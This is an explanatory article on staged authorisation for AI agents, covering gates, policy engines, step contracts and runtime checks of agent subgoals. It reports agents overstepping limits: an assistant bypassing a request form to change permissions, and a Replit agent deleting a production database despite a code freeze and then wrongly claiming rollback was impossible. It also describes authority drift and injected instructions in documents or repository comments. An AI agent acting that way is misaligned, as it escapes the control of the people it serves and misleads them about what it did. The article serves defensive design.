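# Staged authorisation for multi-step AI agent plans

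## What it means to authorise an agent's steps

Staged authorisation is a way of controlling an AI agent that carries out a task in many steps. The person or organisation responsible for the task authorises the agent one stage at a time, and every step that could do serious or lasting damage needs its own permission, which must be valid when the step runs. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling software tools over several steps. It might search a customer database, draft a letter and send it, or find a fault in a program, fix it and release the new version.

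Authorising an agent's steps is a problem in access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. The main principles of access control date from the 1970s, but applying them to language-model agents is recent work, much of it in preprints from 2025 and 2026. Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey that work in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that an agent chooses its own steps towards the goal, and that the conditions that made a permission reasonable can change before the agent finishes.

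### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer without a tool call. A single turn of conversation can include hundreds of tool calls.

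The model emits text that proposes an operation on a file or a server, and other software carries the operation out. Authorisation happens between the proposal and the operation, when software outside the model can let the proposal through, hold it until somebody decides, or refuse it.

The loop also explains why nobody can read the full plan in advance. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, gives an example in which the request "fix the failing tests" might lead to six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Which files the agent will edit depends on errors it has not yet seen. In conventional distributed software, as Zhou and Zhang point out, programmers fix in code which component calls which, so a reviewer can inspect the possible paths beforehand. An agent chooses its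 path at run time, based on what it reads. The first authorisation therefore has to let the agent look around while limiting what it may do with what it finds.

### Grants, approvals and permissions

Zhou and Zhang distinguish several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Authority* is all the resources a party may access and all the effects it may produce. A *permission* is one specific operation that the policy allows, such as reading a particular repository (a project's store of code and its history). A *grant* passes part of the user's authority to the agent, for stated effects and under stated conditions, within the organisation's limits. An *approval* is an explicit decision by a person or a designated reviewer that creates or widens a grant. When a release manager clicks "approve", the click is the approval, and the agent then holds a grant that includes permission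 to publish one version of the program to one server.

A *step* is one proposed operation, usually one tool call with its arguments, and its *effect* is the change it makes outside the agent. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) counts changes such as updating an account, sending a message, writing to a repository and deploying software as durable effects, and places the commit boundary at the last point where the system can still withhold the change. *Commit* is the moment an effect becomes durable. Programmers also use the word for saving a set of edits in Git, the common version-control program. A Git commit in a private working copy matters much less than committing an effect that other people will feel, because the copy's owner can throw it away.

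The *gate* is the point outside the model where software allows, holds or refuses a proposed step. The idea comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, which the field still builds on. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* pictures a wall around each protected object, with a door where a guard checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. A gate is useful only before the commit, because afterwards it can at most report what happened.

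None of these words describes what a tool is technically able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose computer can print the passenger list for a flight. The boarding agent may print it, but the reservation agent may not, because the airline wants the right level of management to review any police request for the list. The gap between what a tool can do and what it may do is much larger with coding agents. Anthropic describes Claude Code's access to the terminal this way: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes build tools, package managers, scripts and system utilities. Claude Code uses separate permission settings to handle whether the developer wants any of them used at a given time.

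An agent can overstep its assigned task even when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was tomorrow. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried the endpoint that changes permissions. Vuppala gives no details of the model or the set-up, so we can't tell from his account how often this happens, but his remedy doesn't depend on the frequency. He argues that the application should refuse that call whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning led to it.

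### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder matter most here. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

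Vuppala illustrates the principle with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her view access to a dashboard. The quick solution is to let the assistant use a shared administrator account. Any nudge to the assistant can then change real permissions, and the log will show the administrator account but not Emily. In the narrow solution, Emily's confirmation is recorded with the agent, her account, the dashboard, and the only permitted action, submitting one request for view access. That authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. Emily must confirm again for a different dashboard or a higher level of access.

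Agents add a complication that Emily's case hides, since what "the job requires" depends on how the agent decides to do the job. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. One processes approved records locally. The other pulls a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable to that plan, while the task itself could have gone ahead with far less disclosure. A system that trims permissions to fit the plan in front of it will miss this completely. They propose choosing the plan and the permissions together. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that reach goal g at an acceptable quality q, let A(π) be the permissions that plan π needs, and let G be the permissions the agent currently holds. The planner first looks for

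π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, a good enough plan that fits inside the existing grant. If the search finds none, the system can ask for a specific extension, settle for a reduced result or seek clarification. This is a way of stating the problem and falls well short of an algorithm. Plans don't always line up from less to more intrusive: one may need sensitive local files and another may need to send harmless-looking data to an outside company, and which of those is worse depends on the policy.

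Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every protected object. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits file and network access, applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside services into agents, have to enforce their own limits. If a team locks down the shell and then connects a deployment tool through MCP, the sandbox alone does not provide complete mediation, because it does not restrict the deployment tool.

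Under this principle, Saltzer and Schroeder are sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check. They add that if authority changes, the system must update the remembered results. Their warning also fits agent approvals, because an approval that an agent collects in the morning and uses in the afternoon is a remembered result.

### Why one check at the start is not enough

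A careful review before the run can be largely sufficient to authorise a fixed script, provided nothing the script relies on changes after the review. Zhou and Zhang give three reasons why relying on such a review fails for agents.

An agent's plan may change after a reviewer has approved it. Suppose the agent sets out to correct a date error in one program and discovers that the fault is in a library that four other teams use. The goal is the same but the effects are quite different, so approval of the original plan gives little reason to think the reviewer would approve the new one. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, authority drift, in which an agent takes a broad objective as permission to expand its scope, modify another worker's branch of the code or act on the live system. The paper lists this among the failures that recurred in long-running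 software work, but does not count the cases. It proposes tying each approval to an exact version of the plan, so that a revised plan needs a new approval.

Text that an agent reads during a task can steer it without having any authority. Suppose a grant allows the agent to send a report to "the partner contact". A trusted company directory identifies that contact as Alice, and a document the agent retrieves contains a line asking it to copy Bob as well. Both texts arrive in the same prompt and are relevant to the task. But the directory entry settles a choice that the grant already allowed, whereas the line about Bob would widen the grant, which the document has no authority to do. A check made before the agent starts can't catch the problem because the agent hasn't opened the document yet. Restricting the form of a source's answer doesn't solve it either. Zhou and Zhang show this with a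 source that may reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation. The reply carries almost no information but can still decide whether confidential data leaves the organisation, so someone must have given the source the right to answer.

A step can also take effect long after it was approved. A message may wait in a queue while its recipient changes jobs. A second agent may continue work that the first delegated to it, even though the first has since changed its plan. A payment request may time out and the agent may retry it, although the original went through. Santos-Grueiro gives a minimal example in which an agent prepares a deployment and the owner then withdraws the only approval for it. The software package, destination and specification have not changed, so a service that checks only for changes to them will still deploy. The approval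 has become stale, here through revocation, the withdrawal of a grant before use.

One approval may cover several tool calls if they carry out a decision that the user has already made. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold and the next call stays within its scope. Requiring a person to confirm every call would make most agents useless. Each step still needs a check that a valid grant covers it, but software can usually do this without asking anyone.

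### An agent that fixes a bug and releases the fix

A software release illustrates the problem. A developer tells an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the repository, edits the code, runs the tests, makes a Git commit and publishes the result to production, the live system that customers use. Santos-Grueiro tested similar tasks by having agents on the software-agent platform OpenHands fix historical bugs in the Requests library. A release service outside the agents' sandbox held one grant for publishing to production and another for publishing to staging, a separate target.

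A step is *consequential* when its effect is costly, shared with other people or hard to undo. The five steps differ greatly in how consequential they are.

| Step | Effect outside the working copy | Undoing it | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | None, unless its contents go to an outside service | Nobody can recall disclosed data | Normally no |
| Edit the code | None | Restore the earlier files | No |
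| Run the tests | None if the tests run in isolation | Depends on what the test code does | No, if isolated |
| Make a Git commit | None while it stays in the working copy | Discard it | No |
| Publish to production | Changes the software that customers run | A rollback restores the code, though not what happened meanwhile | Yes |

Anthropic makes much the same distinction. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Actions on databases, outside services and deployments have no such checkpoint, so the user has to control them through permissions. The entries marked "no" still depend on the circumstances. Running a test suite can send real e-mails, and a Git commit affects other people once the agent pushes it to a shared branch.

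Suppose the developer approves a single prompt at the start, "allow the agent to fix and release", and the harness then gives the agent an open terminal with the release credentials loaded. The agent can publish the fix, but it can also publish a version that it edited after the tests passed, or publish again next week for some other reason. If a comment in the repository contains an instruction to change a second package, nothing outside the model prevents the agent from following it. Pang and colleagues list operations that they do not let their agents perform, including database migrations, writes to production data, force pushes (which can overwrite colleagues' history) and destructive clean-up. With an open terminal and broad enough credentials, an agent could perform any of these, even though an ordinary bug fix doesn't require them. The release might still go well, but that wouldn't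 show that the agent had stayed within what the developer meant to allow.

At MewDesign, the commercial design product that Pang and colleagues build, people authorise the same work in stages. A person must approve one exact version of the plan before an agent may write the code, and one exact revision of that code before it goes to the test environment. Permission to release to the test environment never counts as permission to release to production, and only humans may merge code into the main branch or release it to production. The account comes from the company's own staff and has no comparison group, so it is evidence that a small team can work this way, but not of how much harm the arrangement prevents. For the developer with the bug, the equivalent would be one grant that covers reading, editing, isolated testing and local Git commits, and a separate grant for production that names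 the exact revision and must be valid when the publish command runs.

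## Dividing a plan into stages and choosing where to stop

The developer with the bug now has two grants to give, one for work inside the repository and one for the release. Software has to check every step the agent proposes against those grants, but first someone has to decide which steps can share a grant.

### One cycle of the gate

*A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) describes a gate inside a working agent. OpenClaw is a framework that runs the agent loop. Cedar is a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules and returns the same decision whenever it gets the same inputs. The gate sits just before tool execution, and one cycle goes like this:

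1. The agent proposes a tool call with its arguments.
2. The gate intercepts the call and turns it into a question for Cedar: may this agent perform this action on this resource, given the current context?
3. Cedar evaluates the rules and returns permit or deny.
4. After a permit, the tool runs. After a deny it doesn't, and the gate produces a structured refusal with the reason and, where appropriate, a hint about what the rules would allow.
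5. The tool's output or the refusal goes into the agent's context, and the agent plans its next step from there.

A follow-up, *Beyond Denial* (2026), describes a run in which the agent must create a file containing "Hello World!". The rules permit writing only to two folders for temporary files, /tmp and /var/tmp, and forbid writing to /etc, which holds system settings. The agent first proposes /etc/demo-test.txt. Cedar denies it, and the agent reads the refusal, then succeeds with /tmp/demo-test.txt. If the refusal had ended the run, the user would not have got the file, even though there was a harmless way to create it.

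Returning a reason also carries a risk, because an agent that looks for another way to create the file may find another way to write to /etc. If it has a shell tool that bypasses the gate, it can retry the refused write as a shell command. Such feedback is therefore safe only with complete mediation, which the demonstration provides for OpenClaw's tools by sending every invocation through Cedar.

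Cedar answers only "allow" or "deny", but a gate needs a third answer for steps that must wait for a person. The demonstration handles these steps with rules that permit a previously denied action once further conditions are met. For instance, external e-mail requires explicit approval. A refusal that names the missing approval works as a hold, because the application can then ask someone for it, and Cedar allows the same request once the approval is in the context.

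*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent authorisation, recommends that a blocked action return a "decision packet" for the person who must decide on the request. The packet contains the reason for the stop, a snapshot of the state the software observed, and a proposed next action that the agent has prepared but not executed. The lecture also separates four checks, using the example of a course tool that handles grades. Software can make the first three, which establish that a request has all its fields, that the course and students exist, and that policy lets an agent publish grades at all. Only if the request passes those checks does the gate check whether a person has accepted the exact scores and recipients. This order lets the gate reject malformed and forbidden requests before anyone has to review them.

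The technique is already available off the shelf. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* documents a similar check in a toolkit for building agents, which refuses any tool call that no rule permits and gives the agent the reason. The OpenClaw walk-through shows that the cycle can work, but it covers only one successful retry in a simple file-writing task, so it doesn't show how often an agent recovers usefully from a refusal in a long task.

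### Sorting steps by consequence and reversibility

UT Austin sorts effects into five tiers and gives each a default control. The last column below applies the tiers to the developer's bug.

| Tier | Examples | Default control | In the bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read a repository, inspect logs | Automatic, with narrow credentials | Read the code |
| Local and reversible | Edit a separate working copy, run tests | Automatic, with a record of changes and clean-up | Edit, test in isolation, commit locally |
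| Shared and reversible | Open a draft change for colleagues, place a file in staging | Notify people | Publish to staging |
| External and consequential | Send e-mail, publish a grade, deploy | A person approves the exact effect | Publish to production |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data, replace a root key | Two people, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks, logging and later review | None in an ordinary fix |

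Actions that are harder to reverse are not always more consequential. Nobody can unsend an e-mail, but a one-line message to a colleague is usually trivial. A deployment can be rolled back, but it can do a great deal of harm in the ten minutes before that happens. The tiers are therefore a default, and an organisation will want to move particular effects up or down.

The gate has to classify a step by its arguments and its target, because the tool's name is very little help in identifying the tier. A shell tool can perform steps in all five tiers, and in the OpenClaw run the same write operation was acceptable in one folder and forbidden in another. If the software can't tell which of two tiers a step belongs to, treating it as the higher one may lead to an unnecessary question, but that is usually a less serious mistake than treating it as the lower one.

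The lecture's main case is an incident from July 2025, when the software-business community SaaStr was building an application with an agent on the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day of an eleven-day build, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a destructive migration on the live database, erasing records for about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The same credential gave access to both the development and production databases, so only the instructions kept the agent out of production. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. It misjudged what could be undone even after the fact, so there is little reason to rely on its judgement beforehand. The people who run the system should decide which effects count as reversible, and give the agent separate credentials for reversible and irreversible actions.

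### Holding a task for days

A step in the upper tiers may reach the gate on a Friday evening and wait until Monday for approval. Keeping the agent running all weekend wastes resources, and a crash could lose the task. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a way to avoid both problems with a durable workflow, a program whose progress the platform stores so that it can stop and later resume from the same point. The pause can last months, and no agent has to run during it.

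In Cloudflare's example, an employee submits an expense claim. The workflow checks that the amount is positive, reports that it is waiting, and pauses for up to seven days. If an approval arrives in that time, it processes the claim. Otherwise, it raises an error and the claim goes no further. A companion example schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after twenty-four.

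Developers have to write the check for a missing approval themselves. Cloudflare's timeout-handling example checks whether an approval came back, but its basic example continues to the processing step without checking. According to a UT Austin lecture, an operator's unavailability must never count as implied permission.

Where to pause depends on which component needs the answer. Cloudflare describes three kinds of pause. When an outside MCP server needs input partway through a request, the pause typically lasts minutes. A workflow can wait months or years for approval. The third kind stops model-written code just before it calls a connected service, and lasts until an expiry time the developer sets. A workflow is the natural choice for a production release, since the release manager may be away.

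A long pause can make an approval stale. The expense workflow validates the claim before it waits and uses the same validated record afterwards. This is harmless for the rule that an amount must be positive, but it would not be for a price, a bank account or the current version of a shared branch, any of which can change in seven days.

### Whole plans, single actions and exploration first

With whole-plan approval, the agent lists every operation it intends to perform, a person approves the list once, and the gate refuses anything outside it. The reviewer can see how the operations combine, and so can catch steps that are acceptable individually but not together. For example, two changes might each touch a permitted field but jointly break a rule that the fields must never match. But the agent rarely knows its full plan at the start, so it can either guess which files it will edit or write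 "edit files as needed", an entry that covers nearly everything. UT Austin's lecture makes the same objection to approving a goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone", because the agent chooses the targets, values and recipients only during execution.

Under action-level approval, a reviewer decides on each step just before it runs, when its arguments are known and the information is fresh. But the reviewer loses sight of the whole plan and gets many more requests. The section on who decides at the gate discusses how carefully people read these requests.

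Zhou and Zhang suggest staging the authority differently. The user first authorises limited exploration. The agent uses what it finds to look for an adequate plan within its current grant, and asks separately for any expansion of that grant. This can work because choosing a plan often takes less access than carrying it out. Reading can still be the most sensitive part of a task, as when the agent explores a payroll database. The agent should therefore have no means of sending data out while it explores, so that instructions hidden in a document are less able to make it leak data.

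Most long tasks probably need one grant for exploration, one approval for the plan's routine steps, and a separate decision for each of the few steps in the upper tiers.

At the end of exploration, the planning condition A(π) ⊆ G determines whether the agent needs to ask for anything. Suppose the agent has traced the developer's date error to the library that four other teams use. Its current grant is

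G = {read the repository, edit the program, run isolated tests, commit locally}.

Plan π₁ leaves the library alone and corrects the date inside the developer's program. Plan π₂ repairs the library and publishes the repaired version. They need

A(π₁) = {read the repository, edit the program, run isolated tests, commit locally}

A(π₂) = {read the repository, edit the library, run isolated tests, commit locally, publish the library}.

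Every member of A(π₁) is in G, so the agent can go ahead with π₁. For π₂, it lacks permission to edit the library and to publish it. The right plan depends on the quality threshold q. If only this program must show the correct date, π₁ is good enough. If the other teams' programs must be correct too, π₁ drops out of the candidate set Π_q(g), no remaining plan fits the grant, and the agent should ask for the two missing permissions. The developer alone may not be entitled to grant them, since the other teams depend on the library.

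The example also shows that searching inside the grant first has a weakness, because it favours workarounds. When the grant is narrow and the quality threshold is vague, an agent can end up patching the same fault in one program after another when a single repair would be better.

To search within G, the planner has to know what G contains. *Beyond Denial* adds a query that provides this information. The software gives Cedar the agent and the type of action but leaves the resource unknown. Cedar then reduces its rules to the remaining condition, in this case that the path must lie under /tmp or /var/tmp. With that condition in its prompt, the agent proposes a permitted path on its first attempt. The gate still checks the actual call, because the agent may not follow the condition in its prompt.

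### Making later authority wait for earlier steps

A set of permissions doesn't specify the order in which a plan uses them. A plan that backs up a database and then deletes the original needs the same permissions as one that deletes the original first, so A(π) ⊆ G holds for both plans or for neither. *It's Not Just What Agents Can Do...It's When They Can Do It!* treats the order of actions as part of authorisation and describes two ways to enforce it.

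One method puts the condition in a standing rule. For example, a gate permits deletion of the source records only when the backup status is "verified". Operators can inspect and change the rule without touching the agent, which suits recurring procedures. The other method issues new authority as the task progresses. A deployment agent might begin with a credential for the canary, a trial release to a small part of the system. Once the canary passes its health checks, the monitoring system issues a second credential for the full rollout. This credential names the service and the version, so passing the checks for one version doesn't authorise the release of the next. Either method can also require a person's decision, as when a reimbursement needs both a complete summary and a manager's approval.

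Both methods depend on who reports that the earlier step has finished. If the agent can set the backup status itself, it can authorise its own next step. The canary example avoids this because the monitoring system issues the credential. For the bug fix, a release service could do the same by creating the production grant only after verifying that the tests passed on the exact revision. Until then, a misleading comment in the repository cannot lead the agent to misuse production authority, because the agent has none.

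The idea dates from the 1990s, when organisations were moving paper procedures, such as purchase orders, onto computers, and employees often held permissions before a task began and long after it ended. Atluri and Huang's 1996 workflow authorisation model attached a template to each task. When the task started, the system derived a permission from the template, and that permission lasted only while the task ran.

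Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, modelled authorisation on a signature on a form, which can enable several related permissions at once. Their basic unit, the authorisation-step, records who may sign, who did sign, and which permissions the signature enables. It begins dormant, becomes invoked when a task requests it, and then becomes valid or invalid. A valid authorisation can be put on hold, which disables its permissions without destroying them. Each permission also stops working once it reaches a usage limit. Classical access control describes a permission by subject, object and action. TBAC adds the usage count and the authorisation-step, so the same person can have the right to issue a payment in one task but not in another.

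They connect authorisation-steps with dependencies, which can express the developer's release policy:

- publish(valid) → review(valid): if the publishing authorisation becomes valid, the review must become valid too.
- review(valid) < publish(valid): if both become valid, the review must do so first.
- review(valid) ||| publish(valid): whenever the publishing authorisation is valid, the review must be valid at the same time.

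The second line sets the order of the two events if both occur, but it doesn't require the review to occur, so it needs the first line too. Those two lines still allow someone to withdraw the review before the agent publishes, which the third line prevents. A fourth relation, #, forbids two states from holding together, and could stop the agent from editing the code while the tests run.

Thomas and Sandhu present a conceptual model with a prototype still under construction, so there are no results to apply to agents. More importantly, a workflow designer knew the tasks in advance and could write the dependencies between them, while an agent creates some of its tasks as it works.

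### When the agent invents a new subgoal

A subgoal is an intermediate aim, such as "find out why the release failed" or "restore service first". When an agent adds one, the gate can recheck the whole plan or check only the change. MewDesign takes the first approach by requiring a person to approve one exact version of the plan. Software can also recheck the whole plan if it is written in a form the software can check.

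Zhu and Wang (October 2026) propose a protocol of the second kind in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*. Their smallest example concerns a failed deployment. The agent's permitted actions include selecting an unreviewed version of the software, recording a review, and routing customers' traffic to the selected version. Taking all three actions in that order is safe, but skipping the review sends customers to unreviewed code. A gate that keeps no record of earlier steps receives the same final request in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it either blocks the safe sequence or allows the dangerous one.

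The protocol starts from a root contract that the user has approved. The contract lists the permitted sequences of effects, forbidden states, resources, outstanding obligations and the condition for finishing. Before a new subgoal becomes active, the agent must submit it in the same structured vocabulary, together with evidence that it stays within the contract. The central test is

K_Δ ⊆ K_p ∩ t⁻¹L_C.

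Here K_Δ is the set of effect sequences that could follow from the proposed change, and K_p is the set still open to the parent goal. L_C is the set of sequences that the root contract permits, t is the sequence already carried out, and t⁻¹L_C is what remains of the permitted sequences after t. Suppose the contract permits only the sequence select, review, route, and the agent has already selected the version, so only review followed by route remains. If the agent now replaces its goal with "make production respond" and proposes to route traffic at once, the sequences in K_Δ begin with route, which the contract doesn't allow before review. The checker therefore refuses the new goal before the agent can route any traffic.

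Besides passing the sequence test, a subgoal can't widen the resources, say from one customer's account to all of them, drop an obligation such as the review, or replace the parent's finishing condition with an easier one. The checker returns "allow" or "deny" when it can decide, "indeterminate" when it can't, and "reauthorize" when the policy or a relevant fact has changed. Only "allow" activates the subgoal, and each effect must then pass another check just before it is committed.

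The agent's own explanation has no influence on any of this. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, an Internet-Draft by Sato, gives such explanations a larger role. Before every action, the agent declares what it believes it is doing, its reasoning and its confidence. The system stores the declaration in a tamper-evident log that policies and later reviewers can use. Such a log would help an investigation, but a declaration is weak grounds for permission because an agent that has drifted from its task can describe the drifted step as part of it.

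Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on 48 pairs of cases. Each pair has a benign version and a drifted one, with the same contract, starting state and tools. Half of the 48 templates take their task shape from public agent benchmarks, and the whole set reduces to 25 distinct structures. All six controls in the comparison completed the 48 benign cases. They differed on the drifted ones:

| Control | Drifted cases stopped in time | Completed undetected | Detected only afterwards | Reached a forbidden state |
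|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions, no memory | 4 | 44 | 0 | 33 |
| Permitted effects and resources per goal | 9 | 39 | 0 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 9 | 39 | 0 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 11 | 33 | 33 |
| Full history and proposed continuation | 37 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete protocol | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from memory of earlier steps. The control with access to the full history and the proposed continuation already keeps the system out of every forbidden state. It still lets through 11 cases: five expansions of resources, five uses of outdated authorisation, and one combination of subgoals without the required evidence. The complete protocol explicitly checks for each of these.

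The perfect score should be treated with some caution, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and fixed the expected outcomes in advance, and no language model proposed the subgoals. They describe the set as a test of conformance and don't estimate how often real agents drift. In a further test, two public benchmark runtimes issued 258 prepared operations across 32 cases, and every decision matched the reference. That tests the connection to existing software, but it doesn't show whether a model can express its changing plans in the required form, or how much useful work it would lose when it fails to.

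Zhu and Wang don't claim that checking only the change to a plan is generally faster than rechecking the whole plan. They consider a full recheck a strong baseline and possibly the right choice for small plans. Their median check of a plan change took 84 microseconds on one Apple M4 Max computer, excluding model and network time. The amount of checking grows quickly when subgoals can run in any order. Two subgoals with five distinct effects each can interleave in 10!/(5!·5!) = 252 ways, just under the implementation's limit of 256 continuations. With six effects each, there are 924 ways, so the checker returns "indeterminate".

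Zhu and Wang prove that the agent's effects stay within the root contract if eight assumptions hold:

1. Every protected effect passes through the gate.
2. The effect that the gate checks is the one that the software executes.
3. The model of the system covers what each effect can do, and the system observes the relevant facts correctly.
4. The possible continuations listed for a subgoal include everything it could do within the model.
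5. The checker applies its tests correctly.
6. Policy changes, plan changes and commits follow a single order, so that no effect slips in between a change and the cancellation of old authorisations.
7. The root contract and initial goal are consistent and safe at the start.
8. One user and one root contract govern the whole task.

An open terminal with production credentials breaks the first assumption. The third requires someone to describe the possible effects before the agent starts. That is realistic for refunds, bookings or a release pipeline, where a service offers a few well-defined operations, but much less so for open-ended work on an ordinary computer. The protocol also takes the root contract as given. If the developer types "fix the bug and release it", a model may draft the contract, but the developer's sentence carries no authority until a person or a trusted policy service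 approves the structured version.

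## What the contract for a single step contains

A *step contract* is a checkable record of what one step may do, the conditions it needs, its limits and its expiry. The idea comes from design by contract, which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s as a method for writing reliable programs. A programmer attaches three kinds of statement to a piece of code. A precondition must be true before the code runs, a postcondition must be true when it finishes, and an invariant must be true both before and after. For a function that withdraws money from an account, the precondition might be that the balance covers the amount, the postcondition that the balance has fallen by exactly that amount, and the invariant that the balance is never negative.

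These three statements define a correct withdrawal, but they don't establish that anybody wanted it. The function can satisfy all of them and still pay the wrong person, or pay the right person twice. A contract that authorises a step must therefore also specify who authorised it, the exact target, the limits, the evidence required, the expiry, the number of uses, and what to do if something fails.

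The evidence field is needed because a gate can't rely on its caller to meet the precondition. In Meyer's design by contract, the calling code has that responsibility, a failed check reveals a bug, and programmers may switch the checks off once they have tested the program. But an agent can be wrong about a precondition, or be misled by a document it has read, so the gate has to check the precondition every time, using a source the agent can't alter.

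### A contract for publishing the bug fix

Suppose the agent has corrected the date error in an invoicing program and saved the result as revision 4be91c7. A separate test service ran the tests on that revision at 13:40. At 14:00, the release manager approves this contract:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Authorised by | The release manager, who confirmed with a passkey |
| Agent | The bug-fix agent, acting for the developer |
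| Operation and object | Publish revision 4be91c7 of the invoicing program |
| Target | Production |
| Preconditions | The tests passed on 4be91c7; production is running version 2.4.1; no release freeze is in force |
| Evidence | A signed result from the test service, at most two hours old; the version that the production server reports; the operations team's release calendar |
| Limits | One program, with no changes to the database, the settings or other programs |
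| Postcondition | Within ten minutes, production reports 4be91c7 and its health checks pass |
| Invariant | Every invoice issued before the release keeps its number and total |
| Expiry | 17:00 the same day |
| Uses | One |
| On failure | Missing evidence: hold the step and ask the release manager. False precondition or different details: refuse and return the reason. Failed health check: restore 2.4.1 and alert the release manager. No reply from production: find out what happened before trying again |

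Restoring version 2.4.1 is itself a change to production. The release manager authorises it in advance because waiting for a second approval would leave customers using a broken program for longer.

At 15:10, the agent asks the release service to publish 4be91c7 to production. The service checks that the agent, operation, revision and target match the contract, and they do. The test result is ninety minutes old, production reports 2.4.1, and the calendar shows no freeze. The contract is unused and has not expired, so the service records the single use and publishes the program.

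Suppose that at 15:05 the agent had noticed a spelling mistake in an error message, corrected it, and saved a new revision, a07d2f3. Its request at 15:10 would name that revision, and the service would refuse it because the contract and the test result both cover 4be91c7. The release service has no good way to tell a harmless edit, which this almost certainly is, from a small edit that breaks the program. The agent can have the tests run again and ask the release manager for a new contract.

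The target and the postcondition are easy to write too loosely. In the access-request example from Biometric Update, the workflow looks up Emily's dashboard in a catalogue of dashboards she is allowed to discover, asks her to choose if two match, and then uses the system's identifier, since a display name can change. A missing licence can still prevent Emily from opening the dashboard after an approver has agreed, so the agent checks what the application lets her own account do. A test with a service account would prove only that the service account can open it. Likewise, a health check that runs inside the production server is weaker evidence than one that opens an invoice the way a customer would.

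### Dividing a task until each result can be checked

A server can report which revision it is running, so the postcondition of a release is fairly easy to check. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose "contract-first decomposition", a principle under which no one may delegate a task without a precise way to verify its outcome. If a sub-task's output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps dividing the sub-task until each piece suits an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating platforms for personal service agents, adopts the principle and concludes that planning a task includes deciding beforehand how to show that it is complete.

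The principle works well for the bug fix, which divides into an edit, a test run and a release, each with its own check. It works less well when success is a matter of taste. Dividing "design a compelling logo" produces parts that software can check, such as the file format and dimensions, but those checks don't show whether the logo is compelling. Tomašev and colleagues use the same example and accept that such a task needs repeated human feedback. They also acknowledge that negotiating and verifying contracts adds overhead, and suggest that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the process.

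Being able to verify a step's result also doesn't mean that the agent is allowed to produce it. Checking the recipient's inbox can confirm that an e-mail arrived, but by then nobody can withhold it. The contract for a consequential step therefore has to rely mostly on its preconditions to prevent harm, while the postcondition mainly determines whether to start a repair.

### Semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional contracts

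*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) organises the fields of a step contract into four groups, each of which it also calls a contract. The semantic contract covers exactly what the user is asking for, the evidentiary contract covers what information the agent may rely on, the procedural contract covers what method it may use, and the institutional contract covers under whose authority it acts. The paper's example is an employee's request, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

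| Contract | Content in the rebooking example |
|---|---|
| Semantic | The traveller, booking and destination. The new flight must arrive before the meeting starts, in the same cabin unless somebody approves another. If the meeting time is missing, the agent asks |
| Evidentiary | The current travel policy, the current booking record, and airline inventory less than 15 minutes old. If the policy and the traveller's preference conflict, the policy wins |
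| Procedural | Retrieve the booking, check the policy, search for alternatives, and hold a fare if the rules allow it. To undo this, release the hold |
| Institutional | Act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin, for at most $200 extra. Escalate international trips, visa risks and larger fare increases. Keep the logs for 365 days |

An action lies inside what Armesto and Kolb call the *delegation envelope* if it satisfies all four contracts. With A as the set of actions available to the agent, the envelope is

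D = {a ∈ A : semantic(a) ∧ evidentiary(a) ∧ procedural(a) ∧ institutional(a)}.

If the agent finds a domestic flight in the same cabin for $150 more, the envelope allows it to hold the fare and draft a message to the traveller, but not to buy the ticket.

Separating the questions makes it easier to see how to fix a failure. If the fare comes from a list that is forty minutes old, the agent should download a new list, and asking a manager would waste time. If the fare is $260 more, fresh data won't help, and the agent needs to ask a manager. If nobody has given it the new meeting time, it should ask the traveller before it searches for anything. An agent that responds to all three problems by thinking for longer may still plan the trip for the wrong day.

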